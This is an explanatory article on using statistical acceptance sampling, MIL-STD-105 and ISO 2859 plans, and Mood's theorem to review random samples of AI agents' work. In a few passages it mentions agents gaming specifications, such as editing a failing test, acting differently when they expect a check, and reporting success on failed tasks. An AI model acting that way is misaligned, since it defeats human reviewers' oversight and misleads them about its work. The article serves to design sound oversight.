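# Acceptance sampling for inspecting the work of AI agents

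## How acceptance sampling works

Acceptance sampling is a statistical method for deciding whether to accept a batch of items by inspecting a random few. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed it in the 1920s for telephone equipment, and manufacturers and their customers still use it. Some writers on software now propose using it for the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as editing several files, running commands, revising its plan and then opening a proposed patch.

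Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. A company's agents might produce 500 deliverables a day, such as support replies, document summaries and pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), while its staff can review only 50. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time one proper review takes must not exceed the reviewer time available. With enough time to review a tenth of the output, the company can leave 450 items unread or give all 500 a tenth of the review time they need. Patent offices have tried something like the second option. According to research the paper cites, examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

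When reviewers can't read most items, they have to choose which ones to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people at these companies look at subsets of the cases that AI monitoring systems flag. Elsewhere, engineers tend to read whatever looks important. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) argues that this habit doesn't measure the defect rate in the skipped items, so that rate could double unnoticed. A random sample lets a team estimate the rate, and a few teams already draw one. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey and interview study, describes teams that have a model score each agent response, send low-confidence responses to experts, and also check a random percentage of the high-confidence ones. Acceptance sampling adds a rule, fixed in advance, for what happens to the whole batch when the sample contains defects.

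Unlike telephone parts, agents may engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a requirement or check while defeating its purpose. For example, a coding agent that has to make a failing test pass might edit the test instead of fixing the code. The mathematics below was developed for producers who were sometimes careless or unlucky, so it is important to know which parts still hold when the producer is working against the check.

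### Lots, plans and risks

An item is one unit that a person can inspect, such as a part, a pull request or a support reply. A defective item fails at least one stated requirement, and it counts as one defective item however many requirements it fails. Requirements need not be measurements. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) allows for finish, color and workmanship, which inspectors judge against a standard sample. This kind of inspection is about the closest factory practice comes to judging whether a reply answers the customer's question.

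A lot is a batch of items, made under similar conditions, that the inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. If conditions vary within a lot, the good items made under one set of conditions can hide the bad items made under another. For agents, tianpan.co suggests lots such as one week's dependency updates from a single workflow, and warns against mixing workflows. The sample must also be strictly random. Dodge and Romig pictured drawing it from a bowl of thoroughly mixed, numbered chips, one for each item.

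Under a sampling plan (n, c), the inspector examines n randomly chosen items and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective. Two defect rates guide the choice of plan. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the worst long-run average defect rate that the parties consider satisfactory. The limiting quality is a defect rate so high that the plan should rarely accept a lot that has it. Older texts call the first the "acceptable quality level" and the second the "lot tolerance percent defective".

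Any plan that inspects only part of a lot will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good lot, usually one whose defect rate equals the AQL. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad lot, usually one whose defect rate equals the limiting quality. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on computing such plans, gives the customary values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. With an agent fleet, a wrong rejection wastes reviewers' time, and a wrong acceptance sends bad work to whoever relies on it. The operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the probability that the plan accepts a lot against the lot's true defect rate, so it shows both risks.

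Harold Dodge and Harry Romig set out the method for lots in "A Method of Sampling Inspection" (*Bell System Technical Journal*, October 1929), where they treated how much to inspect as a question of economy. The consumer sets the highest defect rate it will tolerate and the risk it will take of accepting a worse lot, and the producer finds the cheapest plan that meets both limits. In their worked example, a factory that normally produces 1% defective pieces makes lots of 1,000, and the consumer sets a tolerance of 5% defective and a risk of 10%. The cheapest plan is to inspect 130 pieces from each lot and accept the lot if at most three are defective. If a lot fails, the inspector checks the remaining pieces, which brings the average to 164 pieces inspected per lot. A factory whose quality slips therefore pays for more inspection, and Dodge and Romig expected this cost to give it an incentive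 to find the cause.

### The probability of accepting a lot

Suppose a lot of N items contains exactly D defective ones, and the inspector draws n at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance of finding exactly d defective items is the number of samples that contain d of them, divided by the number of all possible samples. Adding up the cases in which the lot passes gives the hypergeometric formula:

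P(accept) = sum, for d from 0 to c, of C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)

When the lot is very large compared with the sample, removing one item barely changes what remains, so each draw has nearly the same chance p = D/N of hitting a defective item. The simpler binomial formula then serves as an approximation:

P(accept) ≈ sum, for d from 0 to c, of C(n, d) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

If the company with 500 deliverables a day treats one day's output from one workflow as a lot and uses a plan with n = 50 and c = 1, the binomial sum has two terms: the chance of no defective items, (1 − p)⁵⁰, and the chance of exactly one, 50 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁹. At a defect rate of 2%, these are 0.364 and 0.372, so the plan accepts such a lot about 74% of the time.

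| True defect rate | Defective items among 500 | Accepted, binomial | Accepted, hypergeometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 91% | 92% |
| 2% | 10 | 74% | 74% |
| 5% | 25 | 28% | 26% |
| 8% | 40 | 8% | 7% |

The approximation is off by at most two percentage points, even though the sample is a tenth of the lot. Both columns assume that the reviewer recognizes every defective item in the sample, but people often miss defects in work that looks plausible.

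The curve falls slowly. By the binomial, the plan reaches the customary 95% acceptance only for lots that are about 0.7% defective, and acceptance drops to 10% only at about 7.6%. Between those rates, either outcome is quite possible, and at 3.3% acceptance and rejection are about equally likely. Changing the acceptance number shifts the curve considerably. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tabulates the plan (52, 3), which inspects two more items and allows two more defects. Under that plan, a lot that is 5% defective passes 74% of the time instead of 28%.

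A steeper curve requires more reviews. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for a lot of 500. To accept 95% of lots that are 5% defective and only 20% of those that are 15% defective, an inspector needs a sample of 51. Lowering the 15% to 8% raises the required sample to 226, nearly half the lot.

### What "AQL 1%" does and does not promise

The current international standard for acceptance sampling aims to press the producer to keep its average quality at least as good as the AQL, with an upper limit on the risk of accepting an occasional poor lot. *ISO 2859-1:2026*, an article about the standard by the American National Standards Institute, states this aim, but it first explains an AQL of 1% the way people often read it, as a limit of one defective item per 100 in the lot. An inspector who has seen only a sample cannot enforce that limit. The plan (50, 1), a normal choice for an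 AQL of 1%, accepts about three-quarters of lots that are 2% defective and more than a quarter of lots that are 5% defective. A 500-item lot that is 5% defective holds 25 defective items. If the lot is accepted, the reviewers found at most one of them, so at least 24 go out.

The consumer's risk also does not give the share of accepted lots that are bad. Dodge and Romig recognized in 1929 that a consumer would prefer a guarantee about the lots actually delivered, but they declined to give one because that share depends on how often the producer submits bad lots. Suppose every lot is either 1% or 8% defective. Under the plan (50, 1), a bad lot has about an 8% chance of being accepted, however many of the other lots are bad. If one lot in ten is bad, bad lots make up about 1% of the accepted lots. If half are bad, the figure is about 8%. If a faulty update has spoiled every lot, all the accepted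 lots are bad, even though the plan still rejects 92% of the lots submitted. A team that wants to know how much of its accepted work is bad therefore needs to know something about its agents as well as the plan.

Dodge and Romig had a method, which they dated to 1927, for capping the average defect rate after inspection. Inspectors check every item in each rejected lot and replace the defective ones. Those lots then contain no defects, which lowers the average across all lots and keeps it below a maximum, whatever the producer submits. For the plan (50, 1) and lots of 500, that maximum is about 1.5%, and it occurs when incoming lots are a little over 3% defective.

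A company that can review only 50 items a day cannot keep up with the plan. Every rejected lot requires another 450 reviews, which take nine days. Even if the agents run at exactly 1% defective, the plan rejects 9% of lots, and the average rises to 90 reviews a day. At 2% defective, the average is about 169. The factory version of the method assumes that someone can always inspect the whole lot after a rejection, but the company turned to sampling because it cannot inspect everything. It would have to handle rejected lots with fewer reviews, for instance by discarding them or having the agents redo them, and the cap of 1.5% would no longer follow from the calculation.

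### Why the number inspected matters more than the fraction

The protection provided by a rule such as "review 10% at random" varies greatly with the size of the lot. Suppose 5% of the items in a lot are defective, and the lot is accepted only when the sample contains no defects. A lot of 100, with a sample of ten, passes 58% of the time. A lot of 500 passes 7% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 0.5% of the time.

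A fixed sample size gives nearly the same protection for small and large lots. The plan (50, 1) inspects 50 items and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. If 5% of the items are defective, it accepts a lot of 500 items 26% of the time and a lot of 5,000 items 28% of the time. The rate hardly changes for even larger lots, although the plan inspects 10% of a lot of 500 and only 1% of a lot of 5,000. This is because each random draw carries about as much information about the defect rate in a large lot as in a small one. Published tables use larger samples for larger lots, but sample size grows much more slowly than lot size. For example, tianpan.co cites about 50 items for a lot of 500 and 125 for a lot of 3,200.

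The fraction sampled does determine the chance of catching one particular item. If a single pull request among 500 would delete customer records, a sample of 50 has a 10% chance of including it, and the company would have to read 475 to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling, which protects against a high rate of defects, therefore offers little protection against a rare defect that does great harm.

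Inspectors can become overconfident when a sample has no defects, but they can quickly estimate how high the defect rate might still be. If the true defect rate is p, the chance that n items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, called the "rule of three", means that after n inspections without a defect, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

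If all 50 sampled items are clean, the limit on the defect rate is 6%. For a finished lot of 500, the hypergeometric formula gives a slightly lower limit of 5.4%, or 27 defective items among the 450 unread ones. Twenty-seven is the largest number that would still produce a clean sample more than 5% of the time. The limit describes how such samples behave over many repetitions. It does not mean that this lot has a 95% chance of being better than 6%, which would again depend on the lots the agents usually produce.

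Tighter limits require many more inspections. A limit of 1% requires about 300 clean items, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. tianpan.co gives 0.1% as a possible AQL for wrong refund decisions. In a lot of 500, 0.1% is half an item, so the lot meets the limit only if it has no defects, and reviewers would have to read all 500 items to show that. At 50 reviews a day, the company could collect 3,000 clean reviews in sixty days, but they would come from sixty lots, so they would support a conclusion about the agents' general performance rather than about any one lot.

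### Judging a lot and judging the process behind it

A lot is a finished set of items, a fixed number of which are defective. The process is whatever produced them, which for an agent fleet means the model, its instructions, its tools and the kind of task. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the purpose of a plan is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. tianpan.co instead recommends using the sample to judge the process, so that a rejected batch of pull requests leads to an audit of the same workflow's recent merges. Both uses are legitimate, but they rest on different assumptions.

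The hypergeometric formula supports a conclusion about the lot as long as the lot was complete before the sample was drawn, the draw was random, and the reviewer can recognize a defective item. The cause of the defects doesn't matter, whether accident or specification gaming, and the defects need not have arisen independently of one another. The conclusion applies only to the lot that was sampled, so tomorrow's 500 items need their own sample.

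To reach a conclusion about the process, the company has to treat each item as an independent draw with the same probability p of being defective. It can then use a binomial model and pool results from many days, which provides much more evidence from the same reviewing effort as long as p stays constant. If the model's supplier releases a new version on day 40, the first 39 days of reviews describe agents that the company no longer runs. If an agent behaves differently when it expects a check, a single p can't describe both its inspected and its uninspected work.

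Standards treat a continuing series of lots differently from a lot that stands alone. ASTM (2018), the American standards body, defines the AQL as the worst tolerable process average over a continuing series of lots. Standards built on the AQL also use switching rules, which tighten or relax inspection according to recent results. ISO (2020), the international standards body, has separate plans for a lone lot that start from the limiting quality, because a lone lot has no recent record for switching rules to use. Buyers who could not risk one bad lot have also chosen plans by the quality of each lot. In *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission adopted the military's sampling plans unchanged for reactor development, but told purchasers to select them by the defect rate they would tolerate in each lot. It explained that the AQL describes quality that is satisfactory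 "as a long term average".

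## MIL-STD-105 and the standards that replaced it

The plan (50, 1) comes from the tables of MIL-STD-105, which the US military used for more than forty years to inspect what it bought. The Department of Defense canceled the standard in 1995, but *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* (Fortini, 2026) explains that the American and international standards that replaced it kept the basic tables. They also kept its switching rules. A team that copies only the sample size and the acceptance number loses much of the standard's protection because it omits these rules.

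### From wartime tables to a civilian standard

Before the Second World War, government inspectors checked every item that the US military bought. In 1942 the Army published sampling tables indexed by AQL, according to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, from a textbook on statistical quality control, credits Dodge and Romig with completing the Army's tables. The chapter describes a scheme in which a supplier whose quality was worse than the AQL moved to tightened inspection and bore the cost of the many lots that inspectors then returned.

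Richter and Lorber date the first version of the standard, MIL-STD-105A, to 1950. Popular accounts often confuse the standard with these wartime tables. *Military Standard 105* (Cook, 2022), for example, places the standard's first publication during the war. Quality Magazine lists later versions from 1958 (B), 1961 (C), 1963 (D) and 1989 (E). A working group from the American, British and Canadian militaries wrote version D, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), which gave the tables their lasting form.

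The Department of Defense canceled version E on February 27, 1995. In its cancellation notice (1995), the department referred buyers to Z1.4, a civilian equivalent that the American Society for Quality Control had first issued in 1981. Fortini attributes the change to a federal policy of using standards from private bodies where practical. A second notice, in 2001, caused some confusion. According to Nimonik's *Whatever Happened to MIL-STD-105*, the notice canceled version E again, this time "without replacement", and referred readers to a different military standard, MIL-STD-1916.

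Z1.4 is still the American standard. Its current edition dates from 2003, and *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports plans to revise Z1.4. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, has changed more substantially with its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), which replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026.

### From a lot to a sampling plan

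A user needs the lot size, an inspection level and an AQL to find a plan in version E, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The inspection level determines the sample size for a given lot size. Level II is the normal choice. Level I gives smaller samples, for cases that need less discrimination between good and bad lots, and level III gives larger ones. Four special levels give very small samples for users who can tolerate large risks.

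The first table gives a code letter for each combination of lot size and inspection level, and each letter stands for a sample size. For a lot of 281 to 500 items at level II, the letter is H and the sample is 50 items. The second table gives the acceptance number for each combination of letter and AQL. For letter H and an AQL of 1%, the acceptance number is one, so the company with 500 deliveries a day gets the plan (50, 1). At level III it would get letter J and the plan (80, 2), which accepts more of the lots that are 1% defective (95% instead of 91%) and fewer of those that are 5% defective (23% instead of 28%).

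The tables also contain double sampling plans, which often reach a decision with fewer inspections. For letter H and an AQL of 1%, the inspector first examines 32 items, accepts the lot if none is defective, and rejects it if two or more are. If exactly one is defective, the inspector examines another 32 and accepts the lot only if all 32 are good. When the agents run at 1% defective, this plan averages about 40 reviews per lot instead of 50 and accepts 89% of lots. On some days, though, it takes 64 reviews, which is more than the company can do.

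Some combinations of letter and AQL have no plan of their own. The user then follows an arrow in the table to another letter and must use that letter's plan, including its sample size. With a strict AQL, the new sample can be larger than the lot. A lot of 100 items has the letter F, which normally means a sample of 20. For an AQL of 0.10%, however, the smallest sample in the table is 125, with an acceptance number of zero, so the rule is to inspect all 100 items. The company's lot of 500 would need 125 reviews at this AQL, or two and a half days' work. At an AQL of 0.025%, the sample is 500, the whole lot.

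Even the sample of 125 does not show that a lot meets an AQL of 0.10%, because by the rule of three, 125 clean items only put the upper limit on the defect rate at about 2.4%. A lot of 500 with five defective items, ten times the AQL, still passes 24% of the time. An AQL plan guarantees the producer that most good lots will pass. The buyer's protection against bad lots depends heavily on what happens over a series of lots.

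### The switching rules

Inspection starts at the normal level. Version E then has the following rules for changing it:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots pass |
| Normal to reduced | The last ten lots all passed under normal inspection; their samples together contained no more defective items than a limit in the tables; production is steady; and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
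| Reduced to normal | A lot fails, a lot passes only under a special rule for borderline samples, production becomes irregular or delayed, or other conditions call for the change |
| Tightened to discontinued | The number of lots rejected during a period of tightened inspection reaches five |

Only a lot's first inspection counts toward these totals. Inspectors apply the rules separately to each class of defect, so a producer can be on tightened inspection for serious defects and normal inspection for minor ones. Once inspection has been discontinued, the producer must take corrective action before it can resume at the tightened level. Version D had a different stopping rule, under which inspection was discontinued after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection. Fortini notes that the successor standards have also changed some details of the switching rules.

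For the company's lots of 500, tightened inspection uses the plan (80, 1). Reduced inspection takes a sample of 20. The lot passes if none of the 20 is defective and fails if two or more are. If one is defective, the lot passes, but the next lot goes back to normal inspection. To qualify for reduced inspection, the company needs ten accepted lots with no more than two defective items in total among the 500 items sampled from them. A fleet with a defect rate of exactly 1% would qualify only about 12% of the time, so reduced inspection is for producers whose defect rate is clearly below the AQL.

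The rules make a large difference when quality is poor. The figures below use the binomial formula and assume that the defect rate stays the same from lot to lot:

| True defect rate | Lots accepted, normal | Lots accepted, tightened | Chance of tightening within the first five lots | Once tightened, chance of discontinuation before a return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 81% | 7% | 12% |
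| 2% | 74% | 52% | 40% | 82% |
| 5% | 28% | 9% | 98% | Over 99% |

If the agents slipped to 5% defective and stayed there, the company would reach discontinuation after about eight lots, having accepted on average a little more than one of them. That is much stronger protection than the 28% acceptance rate for a single lot suggests. At 2% defective, the rules would take longer but would probably stop the fleet too.

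However, the company would find the rules hard to follow. If quality looked doubtful, the standard would require tightened inspection, which takes 80 reviews per lot. The company's staff can do 50 a day, so it would have to slow the agents to about one lot every day and a half or find more reviewers. A team that plans its reviewing capacity around normal inspection will not have enough for tightened inspection.

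### Pressure on the producer

ISO intends the rejection of lots to pressure producers into keeping their average quality at least as good as the AQL. In the scope of the 2026 edition, ISO calls this pressure "economic and psychological". The 1999 edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), describes using the same pressure to induce a supplier to do this, and the Army's 1942 tables already penalized suppliers for poor quality.

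This purpose is why the AQL makes little sense without switching rules. In notes to the definition, the final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), limits the concept to schemes with rules for switching and discontinuation. It adds that the scheme depends on a response to changes in quality, which only the producer can make. The sampling plan itself doesn't improve quality, so a producer who ignores rejections will go on submitting bad lots until the buyer stops taking them.

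According to the draft, the producer and the consumer may be departments of the same company. In a company that runs its own agents, the producer is most naturally the team that chooses the model, writes its instructions and maintains its tools. That team can find the cause when a lot is rejected. Whether the pressure of rejection can influence the agents themselves is a separate question.

### Skipping whole lots

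The largest addition in the 2026 edition is skip-lot sampling, a further reward for producers with good records. A producer on normal or reduced inspection can qualify when the results for the ten preceding lots meet the criteria. Inspectors then examine lots at a frequency of two in five and accept the rest without inspection. They choose the lots at random, so the producer can't know which ones will be inspected.

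ISO describes the procedure as a way to reduce inspection of high-quality products from a producer with a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective quality controls, so a good record alone is not enough to qualify. The new edition therefore gives guidance on qualifying both the producer and the product, and has separate provisions for disqualification and for going back to inspecting every lot. Qualifying an agent fleet this way would involve examining the tests, permissions and release procedures around the agents as well as their last ten lots.

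If each inspected lot still took 50 reviews, the company's average would fall from 50 reviews a day to 20, but it would have much weaker protection against a sudden failure. A lot that is 5% defective would pass 71% of the time, because it has a 60% chance of escaping inspection and, if inspected, a 28% chance of passing anyway. Even a lot in which every item was defective would pass 60% of the time. After a faulty update, an average of 1.5 bad lots would go out before inspectors looked at one, and the first three would all go out uninspected about 22% of the time.

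These figures matter more for agents than for many factories because a new model version can suddenly change the work, and the good record belongs to the old version. A cautious team would treat the update as a new production process and restart with normal inspection, although suppliers sometimes update models without notice.

### The conditions behind the tables

The standards list conditions that must hold for the tables to work. In the foreword to version E, the Department of Defense wrote that the method was based on a series of lots "produced in a stable environment". Each lot should, as far as practicable, contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. Inspectors must draw the sample at random, without regard to the quality of the items. The 2026 edition adds that the lots should form a continuing series from one producer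 using one production process. If there are several producers or processes, ISO tells users to apply the standard to each separately.

Sampling each process separately can require more reviews. Suppose the company's 500 daily deliverables come from three workflows, each of which uses two different models. If each combination of workflow and model counts as a separate process, the company has six lots of about 83 items. At level II and an AQL of 1%, each lot takes a sample of 13, with no defective items allowed. The total rises from 50 reviews a day to 78, yet a bad lot is more likely to pass than before. A lot that is 5% defective passes about half the time. Pooling the six streams into one lot would reduce the number of reviews, but inspectors could then miss a high defect rate in one stream if the other five were good.

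Version E offers a partial remedy for lots with identifiable parts. Inspectors can divide the sample among the parts in proportion to their size and draw at random within each. Every workflow then appears in the sample, but inspectors can learn little about any one workflow from only eight or nine items.

Inspectors can also draw the sample while the lot is still being produced, as long as the lot size is fixed beforehand. If they find enough defective items to reject the lot before it is complete, they reject the items produced so far, and a new lot can begin only after someone has found and corrected the cause. Under the plan (50, 1), the company would stop a workflow when inspectors found the second defective reply of the day, which could prevent several hundred more replies with the same fault.

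All these standards cover software and paperwork. Versions D and E and the ISO standard list "data or records" and administrative procedures alongside manufactured products, and ISO's definition of an item includes a service or an activity, so a support reply or a pull request can count as an item. A team still has to check whether its agents' work meets the other conditions, including a stable process.

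### Known defects, critical defects and second attempts

An AQL of 1% does not entitle a producer to include one bad item in every hundred. In version D, the Department of Defense wrote that an AQL does not imply a "right to supply knowingly any defective unit of product". Version E dropped the word "knowingly", which made the statement broader. A producer who finds a defective item must therefore remove or repair it, even if the lot would pass with the item included. Likewise, a team whose logs show that an agent failed a task and reported success would have to remove or repair that work.

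Some defects are too serious to leave to an ordinary sample. The department called a defect critical if it was likely to create a hazard for people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or an aircraft from performing its function. Under version D, the buyer could require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects. The buyer could also inspect every unit itself and reject the lot as soon as it found one, or sample every lot and reject any whose sample contained one. A pull request that deletes customer records has a critical defect. A sample of 50 would probably miss it, so the team would need to check every pull request for that fault, perhaps with an automatic test.

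Version D also requires that someone re-examine every unit in a rejected lot, and remove or correct all the defective ones, before the supplier can resubmit it. The buyer's authority decides whether the new inspection is normal or tightened, and whether it covers every type of defect or only those that caused the rejection. Without such a rule, a producer could submit the same lot until it passed. A lot of 500 that is 5% defective has a 26% chance of passing the plan (50, 1) on one attempt and about a 60% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh samples. An agent team would similarly raise a bad batch's chance of passing if it reran the review on the unchanged batch, or fixed only the two or three defective items the reviewers found before rerunning it.

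### Why the Defense Department gave up AQLs

The Defense Department turned against AQLs well before it canceled MIL-STD-105. In October 1986 it ordered them removed from military specifications, and in 1987 it limited sampling to plans that accept a lot only when the sample has no defects. Richter and Lorber explain that the older plans might accept a lot with three defects in the sample and reject one with four. Contractors came to believe that the department would tolerate substandard products, and Congress and the public had the impression that it was willing to pay for them. Meanwhile, electronics manufacturers had begun to measure defects in parts per million. MIL-STD-105 was unsuitable for such low rates, as version E states, because its strictest AQL is 0.01%, or 100 per million.

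In 1999, Liuzza and Pap, two officials at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal, defended the new policy in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*. They argued that the department's contracts had always required every item to conform, and that allowing defects in the sample waived that requirement. A minor fault in a $5 part could disable a $5 million system. They also objected to the habits that AQLs encouraged. When a lot passed with two defects, nobody investigated them, and when a lot failed, both sides became skilled at explaining it as a statistical accident. The new policy requires action on every defect.

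The department put the policy into a new standard, MIL-STD-1916, *DoD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product*, published on April 1, 1996. It encourages contractors to replace sampling with process control, which means monitoring production closely enough to prevent defects. Where sampling continues, a lot is acceptable under the standard only if inspectors find no nonconforming units in the sample. If they find any, the buyer withholds acceptance while the contractor takes a series of required actions, and the two sides may then agree to rework the lot, screen it or accept it with a concession. MIL-STD-1916 remains in force, and ASTM's *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (2024) preserves its sampling plans for civilian use.

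Changing the acceptance number from one to zero alters the OC curve considerably. The table uses the binomial formula to compare the company's plan, (50, 1), with two zero-defect plans. The first keeps the sample of 50, and the second reduces it to 29, which gives nearly the same protection as the company's plan against lots that are about 7.6% defective.

| True defect rate | Accepted by (50, 1) | Accepted by (50, 0) | Accepted by (29, 0) |
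|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% | 61% | 75% |
| 2% | 74% | 36% | 56% |
| 5% | 28% | 8% | 23% |
| 8% | 8% | 2% | 9% |

The plan (50, 0) is stricter than (50, 1) at every defect rate, including rates that the company would consider satisfactory. At 1% defective, it holds back about two lots in five. The smaller plan saves 21 reviews and offers similar protection against very bad lots, but it holds back a quarter of the lots that are 1% defective, compared with 9% under (50, 1). This is because, with an acceptance number of zero, the chance of acceptance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls by roughly np when the defect rate p is small. With an acceptance number of one, it falls by only about (np)²/2, so the acceptance curve stays nearly flat for very good lots and then drops.

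Liuzza and Pap concede that zero-defect plans discriminate less well between good and bad lots, but reply that the department isn't using the plans for that purpose. It wants defect rates of between 1 and 100 per million, and a defect in a small sample suggests that the lot's rate is far higher. At 100 per million, a sample of 50 contains a defect only 0.5% of the time, which supports their argument. A clean sample is much weaker evidence that the rate is low. Showing that it is below 100 per million would take about 30,000 clean items, and Liuzza and Pap say that a clean sample does not imply a clean lot.

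A zero-defect plan therefore suits a producer whose defects are already rare enough that each one deserves an investigation. According to Richter and Lorber, the department imposed the rule on contractors who had not reached that point and gave them little guidance, so many contractors and government inspectors went back to checking every item. The company with 500 deliverables a day can't check every item. If 1% of its agents' work is defective, it would do better to start with (50, 1), investigate every defect it finds, and lower the acceptance number as the agents improve. In 1991, one general recommended that the department take a similar approach by reducing acceptance numbers above three by a third and changing every two to a one.

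## What the independence assumption does: Mood's theorem and Deming's rule

A more basic objection to acceptance sampling is that its mathematics supposedly assumes independent defects, whereas an AI agent's mistakes often share a cause. The software company Prove AI makes this argument about agents that process invoices. A tired clerk mistypes digits more or less at random, but a model that misreads the tax field on one supplier's invoices will probably misread it on all of them. Prove AI concludes that a sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it may appear.

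When an inspector draws a simple random sample from a finished lot, the chance of acceptance is the same whether or not the defects are independent, so the objection is wrong about this basic use of sampling, though it is right about some others. In 1943, however, the statistician Alexander Mood proved that if every item is defective independently with the same probability, a sample carries no information about the rest of its lot. W. Edwards Deming, an influential American writer on quality control, used this result to argue against acceptance sampling and proposed a rule that companies should inspect either everything or nothing.

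### Clustered defects in a finished lot

Suppose that 25 of the company's 500 deliverables are defective. They might be scattered across the day's work or all be replies to the same kind of question. Simple random sampling gives every possible set of 50 items the same chance of selection, and in both cases C(25, d) × C(475, 50 − d) of those sets contain exactly d defective items. The plan (50, 1) therefore accepts the lot 26% of the time, however the defective items are arranged.

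The only randomness in this calculation comes from drawing the sample, so the upper limit after a clean sample stays the same even if agents have copied a shortcut from one another.

### Mood's theorem

Mood's theorem concerns the process that fills the lots. Suppose each item is defective independently with probability p, and write q for 1 − p. A lot has N items, and the inspector draws n of them at random. Let r be the number of defective items in the sample and s the number in the remainder. The total, r + s, follows the binomial distribution. Once the total is fixed, r follows the hypergeometric distribution. Multiplying the two gives the chance of any particular pair:

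P(r and s) = C(N, r + s) × pʳ⁺ˢ × qᴺ⁻ʳ⁻ˢ × C(r + s, r) × C(N − r − s, n − r) / C(N, n)

Writing out the factorials and canceling leaves two separate factors:

P(r and s) = [C(n, r) × pʳ × qⁿ⁻ʳ] × [C(N − n, s) × pˢ × qᴺ⁻ⁿ⁻ˢ]

The first factor involves only the sample and the second only the remainder, so the two counts are independent. If the company's agents produce defective items at a steady 2% rate, the 450 unread items contain nine defective ones on average, whether the sample contained none or five.

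An example in the textbook *Statistical Quality Control* shows how little a sampling plan achieves under these conditions. A stable process produces 4% defective items, and inspectors accept a lot of 50 if all five items in a sample are good. They reject 18.5% of lots, yet the accepted lots are still 3.6% defective on average. The improvement comes only from the five good items in the sample, because the other 45 still contain 1.8 defective items on average, which is 3.6% of 50. Once the inspectors have removed the defective items they found, the rejected lots are hardly any worse than the accepted ones.

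Allison and Ude drew too strong a conclusion from Mood's theorem when they argued in *Quality Australia* in January 1991 that a sample contains no information about its lot. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*, replied that the sample is part of the lot, so the number of defective items in the sample must be correlated with the number in the lot. The correlation is √(n/N), or about 0.32 for a sample of 50 from a lot of 500. In Barnett's reading, Mood had shown only that, if the process is stable, the sample's results are no reason to inspect the rest of the lot.

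However, Barnett's reply is little help to a company that corrects the defects its reviewers find. Barnett grants that if inspectors replace each defective item they find with a tested good one, the only defects left are in the remainder, and the original sample doesn't indicate how many there are. The company wants to know how many of the 450 items nobody read are defective, and the sample can help with that only if one of Mood's conditions doesn't hold.

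### Why varying defect rates make a sample informative

The condition that usually fails is that p is the same for every lot. The table compares two fleets that both average 1.7% defective. In the first, every item has a 1.7% chance of being defective. In the second, the chance is 1% in nine lots out of ten, and a fault raises it to 8% in the rest. The table gives the expected defect rate among the unread items, given the number of defective items in a sample of 50.

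| Defective items in the sample | Constant rate of 1.7% | Rate of 1% or 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The first company learns nothing about its unread items from finding three defects, while the second learns that this is probably one of its bad lots. Across the second company's lots, defects are not independent, because a defect in one item makes defects in other items in the same lot more likely. The sample is useful here because of a shared cause of the kind that worries Prove AI.

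Dependence can also work in the other direction. If every lot contained exactly ten defective items, a sample with three would leave seven in the remainder, and a clean sample would leave all ten. Few real processes are that regular. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (1978), the statistician Anders Hald reported that the defect rate usually varies from lot to lot even in normal production. He added that sooner or later a process goes out of control and produces unusually bad lots until someone notices and adjusts it.

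If the defect rate p is constant but unknown, as it may be for a new agent fleet, the first samples still help the company estimate p, and therefore the number of defects in the unread items. Each new sample adds less information as the reviews accumulate.

### The risk in the items that remain

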